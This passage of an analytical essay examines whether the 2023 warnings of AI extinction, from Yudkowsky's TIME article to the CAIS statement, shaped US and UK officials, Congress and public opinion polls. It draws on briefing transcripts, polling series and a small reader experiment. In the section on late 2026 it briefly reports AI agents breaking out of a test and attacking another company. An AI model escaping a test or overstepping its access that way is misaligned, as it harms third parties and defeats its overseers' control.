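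The question just before the laughter is less often remembered but as informative. Within a minute or two, Doocy asked the same official about a hedged warning, the pause letter, and then about Yudkowsky's blunt one. The official had prepared equally for both and gave the same straight answer each time, but the room laughed at the second question first. This comparison is closer than most from 2023, though imperfect. Doocy asked his second question as a deadpan joke, and the pause letter did not mention extinction, so the room may have been laughing at his manner, at Yudkowsky's certainty or at the whole idea of extinction.

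Doocy also changed the prediction slightly. Yudkowsky had written that everyone would die if somebody built a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions. Within a day of publication, Doocy left out that condition and said everyone would die if there was no pause. Fox News printed the original sentence in its own report and attributed it to Yudkowsky.

The White House press secretary and The Independent both confused Yudkowsky's warning with the open letter. Asked about Yudkowsky, Jean-Pierre replied that the White House had seen "the letter" and understood its signatories' concerns. The Independent reported this as a letter from Yudkowsky's institute, which had not written one. Yudkowsky's more radical warning could make the letter seem reasonable only to people who could tell the two apart.

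The blunt warning came up at a White House press briefing within a day, and Fox News quoted a long passage of the article. But the warning got no policy response. Jean-Pierre's office referred Fox News to the National Security Council, which advises the president on security and foreign policy. The Council had not commented after more than 24 hours.

### The briefings of May 30 and 31

The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement on Tuesday, May 30. At that day's White House briefing, a reporter told Jean-Pierre that a group of experts now ranked the risk of extinction from AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and asked whether Biden agreed. The transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), marks no laughter at this point. Jean-Pierre did not say whether Biden agreed. She said AI was one of the most powerful technologies of the time, and that the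 country had to mitigate its risks before it could seize the opportunities. She added that Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris had recently told the heads of AI companies to make sure products were safe before releasing them.

Much of Jean-Pierre's answer to the question about extinction predated the statement. On May 4 the administration had issued a fact sheet containing almost the same words about mitigating the risks first, written for a much broader purpose. A senior official introduced the fact sheet to reporters in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), and Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft and two other companies that day. Boak (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *White House holds news briefing as administration turns attention to AI risks*, that the administration wanted AI to improve lives without endangering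 people's rights and safety.

Jean-Pierre also described the statement as a letter from "Elon Musk and CEOs". Musk had signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement, so she does not seem to have had the list of signatories in mind. Hinton's and Bengio's names may still have made reporters and other officials take the statement seriously.

On May 31, a reporter asked John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, whether the Council took the warning of human extinction seriously. Kirby said that AI held both promise and peril and that "we're taking this extremely seriously", according to the White House transcript (2023). This was a change from two months earlier, when the Council had offered no comment. Kirby did not say whether extinction was likely, but the reporter had not asked him that.

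| | March 30 | May 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the question | Yudkowsky's article, after a question about the pause letter | Extinction statement |
| Who stood behind it | One researcher without academic credentials | More than 350 signatories, including laboratory heads |
| Wording | Everyone will die | Extinction is a risk on the level of pandemics and nuclear war |
| Manner of the question | Deadpan | Plain |
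| What officials had ready | The blueprint of October 2022 | The fact sheet and company meeting of May 4 |
| Reaction in the transcript | Laughter | None marked |
| Substance of the answer | A comprehensive process is under way | Mitigate the risks first; companies must make products safe |

Blunt warnings may have helped because reporters and officials had to get their laughter over with before they could hear the word "extinction" calmly. The change could also be credited to famous scientists and hedged wording, since White House officials laughed at the blunt amateur and listened to the eminent moderates. Both explanations fit what happened. With only two briefings to compare and at least five differences between them, nobody can tell which difference mattered.

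The sober answer about the pause letter on March 30 slightly favors the second account, because it shows that a warning signed by eminent people could get a serious response without an earlier warning to prepare the way. But the change between March and May was smaller than it looks. Jean-Pierre had already said in March, between the jokes, that the administration was taking this very seriously. By the end of May officials had stopped laughing and had a better text to read from, but they had still not said that AI might cause extinction.

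### Britain before the extinction statement

British officials had written about the danger well before anyone raised it in the White House briefing room. The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) included a section on AI risk, safety and long-term development, and said the government took seriously the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence whose aims do not match those of its makers. On March 29, 2023, the day the TIME article came out, ministers presented to Parliament a policy white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. It set out plans for a central team to watch for risks across the economy, including improbable but grave ones such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence.

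CSER, the Cambridge centre that Martin Rees had helped to set up in 2012, published a *Response to AI regulation white paper*, in which a researcher called this passage encouraging and looked forward to advising the government. Since white papers take months to write, Yudkowsky's article cannot have prompted this one to mention existential risk, and the Bankless interview, five weeks earlier, is very unlikely to have done so. A decade of patient academic work, written in a less dramatic style, is a more likely source. So before the blunt warnings reached a mass audience, British officials could already discuss existential risk in a government document, as long as they described it as improbable.

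That spring, the prime minister began to talk about existential risk from AI. On May 24 Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Their joint account, the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed, ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI* reported that Sunak had not publicly acknowledged such a threat before. The acknowledgement came in a summary of the conversation, which did not quote him directly.

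Sunak's meeting with the three executives took place six days before the extinction statement, which all three went on to sign, so the statement did not introduce him to the idea. Someone at the meeting may have had Yudkowsky's two-month-old article in mind, but the executives could raise the subject with Sunak much more directly, in person.

### Sunak's answers

Sunak shared the extinction statement on Twitter the day it appeared and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". According to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*, he told broadcasters that people would be worried by reports of an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear war, and that he wanted to reassure them. He had raised AI with other leaders at the recent G7 summit in Japan and would raise it with Biden the following week. He did not question whether the subject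 belonged in politics, and he cited his meeting with the company heads as proof that he was dealing with it.

Sunak was much less definite about what he would do. Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, pointed out a day later that the government remained "keenly light touch". The March white paper had left regulation to each industry's existing regulators, and the warnings of extinction had not changed that plan.

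In early June Matt Clifford, who was advising Sunak on AI, said in a television interview that within about two years AI systems might be powerful enough to help kill many humans, though not all. Some newspapers turned this hedged statement about weapons and cyberattacks into a blunter warning that the world had two years to save itself, and Clifford complained that the headlines did not reflect his views. Officials who watched this had good reason to choose their words more carefully. The episode also suggests that the press did not depend on Yudkowsky for alarming stories.

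Sunak chose his words carefully. On June 7, before seeing Biden, he said he wanted to avoid "scaremongering", according to LBC's *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics* (2023). At London Tech Week, where he appeared with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a signatory of the statement, someone asked him whether he believed there was an existential risk. The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* reports that he talked first about jobs and misuse, then about systems that turn out to have abilities their creators did not foresee. He linked these to very significant risks "that some would call existential", without saying that he held that view himself.

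Sunak's fullest statement came in a speech at the Royal Society on October 26, a week before he hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) lists the dangers in what seems to be rising order of severity and falling order of likelihood, from weapons, terrorism and crime to the "most unlikely but extreme cases", in which humanity loses control of a superintelligent AI. Sunak then read out the extinction statement in full. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had quoted the same sentence in her State of the Union address in September.

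Sunak also explained why he took the risk seriously, which politicians seldom do. He said leaders had a responsibility to act because so many of the biggest AI developers were warning of it. This is the best direct evidence of what moved a head of government in 2023, or at least of which reason he thought would persuade others. That reason depended entirely on who was giving the warning. Yudkowsky was not a developer, and anyone who cited him would have had to explain the passage about airstrikes.

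Sunak quoted the extinction statement but also reassured his listeners. He said that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk, that he did not want to be alarmist, and that some experts thought it would never happen. He also said that Britain would not rush to regulate AI, because nobody can write sensible laws for something they do not yet understand.

### What Britain did

Sunak's government had already put £100 million into a taskforce on AI safety. He now announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models for dangers ranging from bias to the most extreme risks, arguing that companies should not judge the safety of their own models. He published the government's analysis of the risks, including an assessment by the intelligence agencies. He also proposed an international panel of experts, modelled on the one for climate change, to report on the state of the science.

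In June the government had picked Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. In April he had published a long essay in the Financial Times warning that a race to build "God-like AI" might end in the destruction of the human race. The essay was vivid and widely read, but it counts here as a hedged warning because Hogarth presented destruction as a possibility. His appointment shows that a person could warn of extinction in a national newspaper and get an important public job two months later. It is not a good example for the attention defense, because there is no sign that Yudkowsky's articles and interviews made Hogarth's essay easier to publish. Hogarth was a wealthy investor with his own standing, and newspapers had printed warnings from such people for years.

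In the same speech Sunak promised nearly £1 billion for a supercomputer and £100 million to speed up the use of AI in medicine. A government that believed Yudkowsky's forecast would have been shutting down large computers. Sunak treated extinction as a proper subject for a prime minister's speech but rejected nearly everything Yudkowsky had asked for.

The summit on November 1 and 2 showed how strong a warning other governments would endorse. Sunak had said beforehand that he would push for the first international statement on the nature of the risks, and he got one. The Bletchley Declaration, endorsed by the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It did not use the word "extinction", which Sunak had quoted six days earlier. A leader could evidently quote a stronger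 warning than 28 governments could agree to write. Neither Sunak's earlier remarks nor the declaration committed anyone to a pause.

The extinction statement included no specific policy proposals, so a politician could endorse it and then choose almost any policy. Sunak, for example, kept the one he already had.

### The United States Congress

Senators were already interested in AI when the TIME article appeared, but mostly in its ordinary uses and misuses. Mike Rounds, a Republican leader of the Senate's AI caucus, told Fox News that week that AI should meet the same standards of ethics and privacy as everything else. Gary Peters, the Democratic chair of the homeland security committee, had recently held a hearing on AI's advantages and drawbacks and planned to hold more.

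When Sam Altman testified to a Senate subcommittee on May 16, its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, misunderstood one of his earlier warnings. Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own nightmare. Altman answered by talking about jobs. Gary Marcus, testifying beside Altman, told the senators that he did not think unemployment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman had still not named it. Altman then said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world.

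Two weeks before the extinction statement, Blumenthal could read a sentence about the end of humanity into the Senate record without embarrassment because it came from Sam Altman, the head of the company that had made ChatGPT. The sentence was eight years old, and Blumenthal apparently did not take it literally. Altman avoided the subject even though a senator had given him an opening, so the warning was quoted but extinction was not discussed. He may have thought it still sounded absurd in that setting, or that a company seeking friendly regulation had better talk about something else.

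By December, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had held nine closed forums on AI that autumn, one of them titled "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treated extinction as a policy problem like any other. It compared the problem to dangerous asteroids, on which NASA spends about $150 million a year although a collision is very unlikely. It also acknowledged a "dearth of mature ideas" for limiting the risk from AI. Legislators could now discuss the danger, but they had few finished proposals to vote on.

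Examples like these are easy to cherry-pick. Better evidence would come from counting, week by week, how often members used "extinction" or "existential risk" about AI in the Congressional Record and in Hansard, the British Parliament's official record. Someone would have to read each passage, because politicians also call elections and factory closures existential. Even a sharp rise after March 29, 2023 would be hard to attribute, because the pause letter also reached the press that day.

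### Did blunt speakers reach officials directly?

Politicians and officials did hear from some of the people who warned bluntly of extinction. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, took part in Schumer's forum on doomsday scenarios and submitted a written statement. Connor Leahy proposed his "kill switch" to the House of Lords, and Soares says congressional staff received him well in the summer of 2023. A Senate invitation to MIRI would have been hard to imagine two years earlier, and the fame Yudkowsky won in the spring may well have helped bring it about.

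But being invited is different from changing a decision. Evidence of influence would be an official saying that the TIME article or a meeting with MIRI changed their mind, or a draft law that takes something from Yudkowsky's proposal rather than from the many milder ones. The 2023 briefings and speeches described above contain neither. Yudkowsky's words came up in them only because Doocy quoted them, whereas Sunak and von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement unprompted.

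This counts against the attention defense, though less heavily than it may appear. An official alarmed by the Bankless episode would still have cited Hinton in public, because citing Hinton was safe. Politicians routinely take an idea from someone disreputable and attribute it to someone respectable. If that happened here, the evidence would be in private emails and people's memories. Few people have looked for it there, and anyone who gave an account would have a stake in the answer. The critics' explanation, however, doesn't require any hidden influence. Executives and scientists told politicians about the risk in meetings with published dates, and the politicians then repeated it in much the same words.

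### The window in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026 the risk had become an ordinary subject of high politics, and some of the people asking for restraint ran AI companies. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said that he agreed. President Donald Trump replied in effect that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Trump had to discuss a slowdown publicly in order to refuse it, so a slower pace is now something that serious people propose. No major government has come close to adopting an indefinite worldwide shutdown.

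The warnings of 2023 may not explain this change, because the behavior of AI systems gave politicians new reasons to worry in the meantime. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, Hugging Face, and other incidents followed. These events would have alarmed officials even if Yudkowsky had not written for TIME three years earlier. Like ChatGPT in 2023, they had a large influence on the discussion at the time, and nobody can separate their effect from that of the warnings.

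The earlier warnings may have prepared officials to see such an incident as a loss of control and not merely a security failure. This is plausible, and officials' explanations of their alarm could provide evidence for it. But hedged warnings from Hinton, Bengio and the laboratories would have prepared them in the same way. The incidents lend some support to those who said that these systems would be hard to control, although nobody died and the incidents do not confirm that AI will kill everyone. Even if the warnings were right, politicians may have come to recognise the danger for entirely different reasons.

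## What opinion polls show before and after the warnings

In a January 2023 poll, before Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, more than half of Americans said they were at least somewhat worried that AI could threaten the existence of the human race. When the extinction statement came out later that year, Rishi Sunak said that people would be worried by reports of an existential risk. Polls show no clear rise in worry in spring 2023, when the warnings were made, and a fall over the following year and a half.

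The most useful evidence comes from pollsters who asked the same question more than once, since a single poll cannot show change. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* says that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI is rare.

### Worry before the campaign

Monmouth University has the best series of polls that begins before ChatGPT. It asked Americans by telephone how worried they were that intelligent machines "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". Of the 1,005 adults polled between March 30 and April 2, 2015, 16 percent were very worried and 28 percent somewhat worried, or 44 percent in all (Monmouth University Poll). Of the 805 polled between January 26 and 30, 2023, 25 percent were very worried and 30 percent somewhat worried, or 55 percent in all (Monmouth University Poll, 2023). Monmouth released the 2023 results on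 February 15, five days before the Bankless episode, according to *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023).

The rise in worry is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Monmouth reports a margin of error of 3.1 points for 2015 and 5.7 points for 2023, but only the 2023 figure accounts for how the sample was drawn. If the 2015 figure needs a similar correction, the 11-point rise has a margin of error of about 8 points.

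Americans' general view of AI barely changed over those eight years. The share who expected it to do more harm than good was 42 percent in 2015 and 41 percent in 2023, and 39 percent had given the same answer to another pollster in 1987. The share who thought that thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy went from 72 to 73 percent. Of the questions about AI's broad effects, Americans became clearly more pessimistic only on the one about human existence.

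ChatGPT may have contributed, since it was two months old by then and 60 percent of respondents had heard of it or something like it. Musk and others had also been warning about AI for years, and even the 2015 figure came after some warnings, since Hawking had spoken to the BBC only a few months earlier. But in both years, people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing. If news about chatbots or famous people's warnings had caused most of the worry, people who had heard a lot should have been more worried than the rest.

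Advocates have often slightly overstated what the 55 percent figure shows. Akash's *The Overton Window widens*, for example, lists it as the share of the public who say AI could eventually pose an existential threat. But Monmouth asked how worried people were, and a person can be somewhat worried about something she thinks very unlikely.

The other survey with a wave from before ChatGPT is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, an American research organisation, runs it mainly to learn how people regard AI systems that might have feelings. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (2024) describes a first wave of 1,232 American adults in November and December 2021 and two more waves in 2023, with 3,500 responses in total. *Public opinion on AI safety*, a summary of the results, reports that Americans came to expect more harm from AI between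 2021 and 2023. They also strongly supported regulating AI and slowing it down.

AIMS is less helpful than Monmouth on extinction. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* explains that the Sentience Institute added its supplement on AI safety and existential risk only in 2023, so those questions have no 2021 results for comparison. For the repeated questions, the institute kept the same method apart from one small change of wording, but it advises caution about a trend with only two points. Both polls are consistent with growing public unease about AI, but only Monmouth's second wave is clearly early enough to rule out Yudkowsky's interviews as a cause.

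### Polls from the spring of 2023

On April 3, five days after the TIME article, the polling company YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov (2023) found that 19 percent were very concerned and 27 percent somewhat concerned, 46 percent in all.

Critics pointed out that YouGov had primed its respondents. Just before this question, it had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause, quoting the pause letter's phrase about "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov ran a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, from April 7 to 11. It asked first about the end of humanity from any cause, then listed AI with eight other possible causes. It also let people answer that it was impossible for AI to end the human race, and moved the pause question to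 the end. Ten percent chose "impossible", but 46 percent were again concerned, so the priming had apparently made little difference.

YouGov had no earlier poll to compare with, so the nearest comparison is Monmouth's 55 percent in January. YouGov's figure was nine points lower, mostly because the pollsters treated people without an opinion differently. About 13 percent of YouGov's respondents said they did not know, while almost nobody in Monmouth's poll did, because its interviewers did not offer that answer. Among people who gave an opinion, 55 percent were worried in January and 53 percent were concerned in April. The share hardly changed even though the public saw Bing's outbursts, GPT-4, the pause letter, and Yudkowsky's podcasts and article between the two polls.

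This comparison is suggestive at best. YouGov surveys a panel of volunteers online, and its phrase "the end of the human race" is stronger than Monmouth's "threat" to its existence. The age patterns also contradict each other. In Monmouth's poll, 46 percent of adults under 35 were worried, compared with 61 percent of those aged 55 or over. In YouGov's second poll, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned, compared with only 30 percent of those aged 65 or over. The age pattern cannot have reversed in ten weeks, so the two companies must be reaching different kinds of people or getting different kinds of answers from them. Differences that large could easily hide a change of five points in the total.

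According to *Poll* (2023), a news report on the results, Reuters and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 4,415 adults online from May 9 to 15. The survey began a week after the news that Hinton had left Google and ended the day before Altman's Senate hearing. It produced the 61 percent figure that the Center for AI Safety later cited. HotHardware's *Most Americans Fear AI Is A Threat To Humanity* reports that 22 percent disagreed and 17 percent were unsure.

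The 61 percent is higher than either of the earlier figures, but it does not show that worry had grown by May. Journalists described the danger in the question as a threat to civilization, a risk to humanity or a threat to humanity's future, and a person might agree with any of those while thinking of propaganda or mass unemployment. The figure also measures what people believed AI could do rather than how much they worried about it. More than two thirds said they were anxious about AI's adverse effects, which include far more than extinction.

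In YouGov's first poll, 69 percent supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13 percent opposed it. In the second poll, YouGov randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the question.

| Version of the question, April 7–11, 2023 | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| Mentions the letter and its signatories' fears (same wording as the first poll) | 61% | 19% |
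| Also mentions critics who said the letter overstated the risks | 60% | 20% |

With about 330 people per version, the differences in the table could be chance. Support for the same wording differed more between the polls, at 69 percent in the first and 61 percent about a week later. The letter may have been most persuasive while it was fresh news, although the second poll also used a slightly different population and asked its questions in another order. Most Americans told YouGov they would accept a pause, but none of these versions described the indefinite worldwide shutdown that Yudkowsky wanted.

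### Prompted and unprompted worry

In all these questions, the pollster named the danger and asked people to react to it, which can inflate concern. In YouGov's second poll, 43 percent of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race when asked before any particular cause had been mentioned. Later in the same poll, 46 percent were concerned that AI would end it, and 66 percent that nuclear weapons would. These answers are inconsistent, since anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity is concerned that humanity will end. YouGov notes that people are more likely to express concern once a pollster mentions a possible cause, and calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it.

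The poll also gives a rough idea of how many people will say they are concerned about almost anything. One in four were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes on the list. AI came fifth, behind nuclear weapons, world war, a pandemic and climate change. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. Some people probably meant that they thought AI was likely to kill everyone, and others that it would be dreadful if it did.

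In an unprompted question, the pollster asks what might wipe out humanity, or what the country's most important problem is, without suggesting answers. Someone who answers "AI" must already have had it in mind, so unprompted answers are a better sign of attention than prompted ones. Attention is what the blunt warnings are supposed to have won, and agenda-setting theory predicts this kind of effect. A politician deciding whether to raise the subject would also learn more from unprompted answers, because voters seldom reward anyone for addressing a fear that they express only when a pollster brings it up.

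Pollsters ask such questions much less often, though the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, did find a rise in unprompted mentions of AI in 2023. Some surveys fall in between, because they make people choose from a list. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 American citizens picked up to three likely causes of human extinction in August 2025. Sixteen percent chose robots or AI, compared with 55 percent for nuclear war, 34 percent for climate change and 22 percent for an asteroid. Two months earlier, however, 43 percent had told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Between 9 and 16 percent chose AI in each of the countries covered by YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, so the American figure was not unusually low.

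The gap is wider when people rank political issues. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between May 29 and June 3, 2026. About 27 percent said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Only about 2 percent of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, since the other 25 percent who thought it likely ranked AI lower. Most of the voters who put AI in their top two must therefore have had other reasons, such as jobs.

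Many of the quarter of American voters who seem to share Yudkowsky's belief probably hold it so loosely that it has no effect on what they do. Some may take it seriously and still rank two other things above it, since someone who expects extinction in fifty years may reasonably care more about rent when voting, but it is hard to believe that this is true of all of them.

### What the early worry means for the defense

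In January, before the blunt warnings, 55 percent of Monmouth's respondents were already worried. The April polls show no sign of a jump, although the 44 percent who were not worried in January left room for one. This weakens one version of the attention defense, which holds that the warnings made extinction a serious subject by persuading the public. If they had, worry should have been low before them and much higher afterwards.

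A defender can answer that if Yudkowsky's part was to break a taboo, he did not need to change anyone's mind, only to show people who were already worried that they could say so aloud. This argument depends on the public having been worried beforehand, and Monmouth found that it was. The finding also fits what Yudkowsky's friends had told him about people outside the technology industry.

This answer would fit almost any poll. Defenders could have said that Yudkowsky persuaded people if worry had risen in April, and since it did not, they can say that he gave people permission to speak. To test the claim about permission, pollsters would have had to ask different questions, such as whether respondents had talked about the danger with anyone in the past month, or what share of other people they thought were worried. If the average guess had risen from 15 percent in January to 50 percent in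 June, that would be good evidence that people had begun to talk openly about their worry. None of the 2023 polls described here included such a question.

A poll can also make people feel freer to speak. Six days before the TIME article, Akash cited Monmouth's 55 percent to encourage people to speak up. Yudkowsky's defenders say his bluntness had the same purpose.

Journalists, scientists and officials mattered more than the general public because they could put their careers at risk by calling AI frightening. Most people could say so to a telephone interviewer without that risk, and a survey of 800 adults includes hardly anyone from those three groups.

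### Whether the level of 2023 lasted

YouGov has repeated its question about the end of the human race several times since April 2023.

| Dates | Americans surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 3, 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| April 7–11, 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| November 20, 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November 27–December 3, 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| June 27–30, 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

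Concern was slightly lower in late 2023 than in April, even though YouGov (2023) reported the later figure less than three weeks after the Bletchley summit, when the subject had been in the news for months. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports that a year later concern had fallen to 36 percent, ten points below April 2023, a drop too large to be chance. By June 2025 it had risen again to 43 percent (YouGov, 2025). Over roughly the same months, the share who expected AI to affect society badly rose from 34 to 47 percent, so the fear of extinction seems to have returned as part of a growing pessimism about AI in general.

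Fewer Americans told YouGov in 2024 that AI extinction concerned them. That decline counts against the warnings if their success is measured by what the public believes, but it counts less against the claim that they made extinction discussable. Extinction stayed on the agenda that year, as California's legislature debated SB 1047 and governments were setting up institutes to test AI for extreme dangers.

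General unease about AI followed a different pattern. The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 percent in 2021 and 38 percent in 2022, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). It jumped to 52 percent in 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent since. The latest wave surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026). But Pew asks about daily life, where people were encountering chatbots at work and in their children's homework, so ChatGPT explains the jump at least as well as any warning of extinction. Gallup (2026) found a dip more like YouGov's. The share who thought that AI does more harm than good fell from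 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026.

In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By late summer 2026, YouGov was finding a clear political divide. Its *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives are now concerned. Unless concern among moderates has fallen sharply, the national total is higher than in 2023.

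Other recent polls gave larger numbers, partly because their questions were easier to agree with. Between September 13 and 15, 2026, the research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Headlines such as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* added the three groups together. Only the 17 percent hold a view close to Yudkowsky's. At the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 73 percent concerned about a potential threat to human survival, although Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

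Support for a pause, however, does not seem to have grown. In the Politico poll, 48 percent favored pausing development and 31 percent wanted it to continue, while in April 2023 YouGov had found at least 57 percent in favor and at most 22 percent against. But YouGov asked about a six-month pause on "some kinds" of AI, which is a smaller request than the Politico poll's pause with no stated end. People may also find it easier to support a pause when no politician is seriously proposing one.

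The 2023 warnings probably didn't cause this latest rise in fear. They reached Americans across the political spectrum, so a delayed effect should have appeared among conservatives too. By September 2026 people had newer reasons to be afraid, including AI agents that had broken into a company's systems and Anthropic employees who warned publicly that AI could kill everyone. President Trump had also rejected a slowdown, while Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, so liberals and conservatives had different political leaders to follow on the issue.

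## What experiments show about readers of blunt warnings

Pollsters seldom know which warnings a respondent has come across, but experimenters can question people before and after they read a particular one. In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory, the Dutch non-profit that had been asking people what might wipe out humanity, did this with Yudkowsky's TIME article. The study seems to be the only experiment on the article itself, but it was small and had no control group.

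### Yudkowsky's article and six other items

The Observatory ran seven surveys, each with 50 American adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each survey, participants read or watched one news item about AI. Before and after it, they listed three events that might cause human extinction in the next century, estimated the chance that AI would cause it, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. The Observatory then counted how many participants showed more awareness of AI in their second list than their first.

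| Item | Participants with higher awareness | Rise in mean stated chance of extinction | Rise in mean concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | about 8 points | 1.5 |
| TIME, Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| CNN, Stuart Russell on a pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
| TIME, Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | about 4 points | 1.3 |
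| Fox News article on Hinton | about 30% | about 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video on the White House | about 30% | about 8 points | 0.7 |

Yudkowsky raised awareness about as often as two professors who were arguing for a pause. The Economist did slightly better, but among 50 readers 52 percent is 26 people and 48 percent is 24. The margin of error on Yudkowsky's figure is

1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 50) ≈ 0.14

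or 14 points either way, and the margin on a difference between two such figures is about 20 points. Yudkowsky's article may really have been 16 points better than The Economist's, or 24 points worse.

Only the gap between Fox News and the leading items is large enough to take seriously. Together, the top four items raised awareness in 49 percent of 200 people, and the two Fox items in about 30 percent of 100, a gap of 19 points with a margin of error of about 11. The Observatory attributes the gap to trust, since more than 80 percent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNN, CNBC or TIME, compared with 55 and 62 percent in the two Fox surveys.

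The 11-point rise in the stated chance of extinction is the result that most favors bluntness. The Observatory does not report how much individual changes varied. If their standard deviation was 20 points, the rise has a margin of error of about 5.5 points, so it is clearly above zero but not clearly above the 9 points for Russell and Marcus. Chance also usually inflates the highest of seven noisy averages.

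The two TIME articles make a better comparison, because they appeared in the same magazine within weeks of each other and made similar arguments. Otto Barten, who founded the Observatory, wrote the drier one with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy is as pessimistic as Yudkowsky, and according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) he puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99 percent. Yudkowsky's readers raised their estimates by 11 points and Barten and Yampolskiy's readers by about 4, but concern rose by 1.3 in both groups. So the blunter article may have had more effect on the number people wrote down without making them any more worried than the drier one did, perhaps because they had just read that everyone will die and still had a very high number in mind when they filled in the questionnaire.

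Even this comparison is uncertain, because the 7-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, assuming the same spread. The articles also differed in length and in what they called for, and the Observatory found that longer articles tended to raise awareness more. There is little reason to suspect favoritism, since the Observatory reported that its own founder's article was among the weakest.

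### Problems with asking the same people twice

The Observatory had no control group, meaning people who answered the questions twice but read about something else in between. The changes it measured therefore have two parts:

observed change = effect of the item + effect of taking part

Part of the second term is a demand effect, in which participants guess what the researchers hope to find and act accordingly. Someone who lists three causes of extinction, reads an article about AI killing everyone and is then asked to list three causes again needs little persuasion to write "AI". Most of the 48 percent may just have noticed what the article was about.

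Going by its title, the Fox News video probably showed the White House briefing at which reporters and the press secretary laughed at Doocy's question. If so, about 30 percent of viewers became more aware of AI as a cause of extinction after watching people laugh at the idea. This may be a real effect, since even mockery can spread awareness. It may equally be a demand effect, and there was no control group to distinguish the two.

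This problem affects comparisons between items less, because all the participants answered twice and subtracting one result from another removes whatever the groups had in common. But the Observatory describes seven separate surveys, not one sample divided at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. According to the Observatory's *Paper Summary*, women and people with a bachelor's degree changed their views more than others did in its first round of research. In a group of 50, a few extra women or graduates could make an item look more persuasive than it was.

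The participants answered the second set of questions in the same survey as the first, so nobody knows how long the changes lasted. In a report on its earlier work, the Existential Risk Observatory cited research suggesting that 15 to 20 percent of readers change their opinion after reading an opinion piece, and that about half of those changes last. If half the effect of Yudkowsky's article also faded, 5 or 6 of the 11 points would remain.

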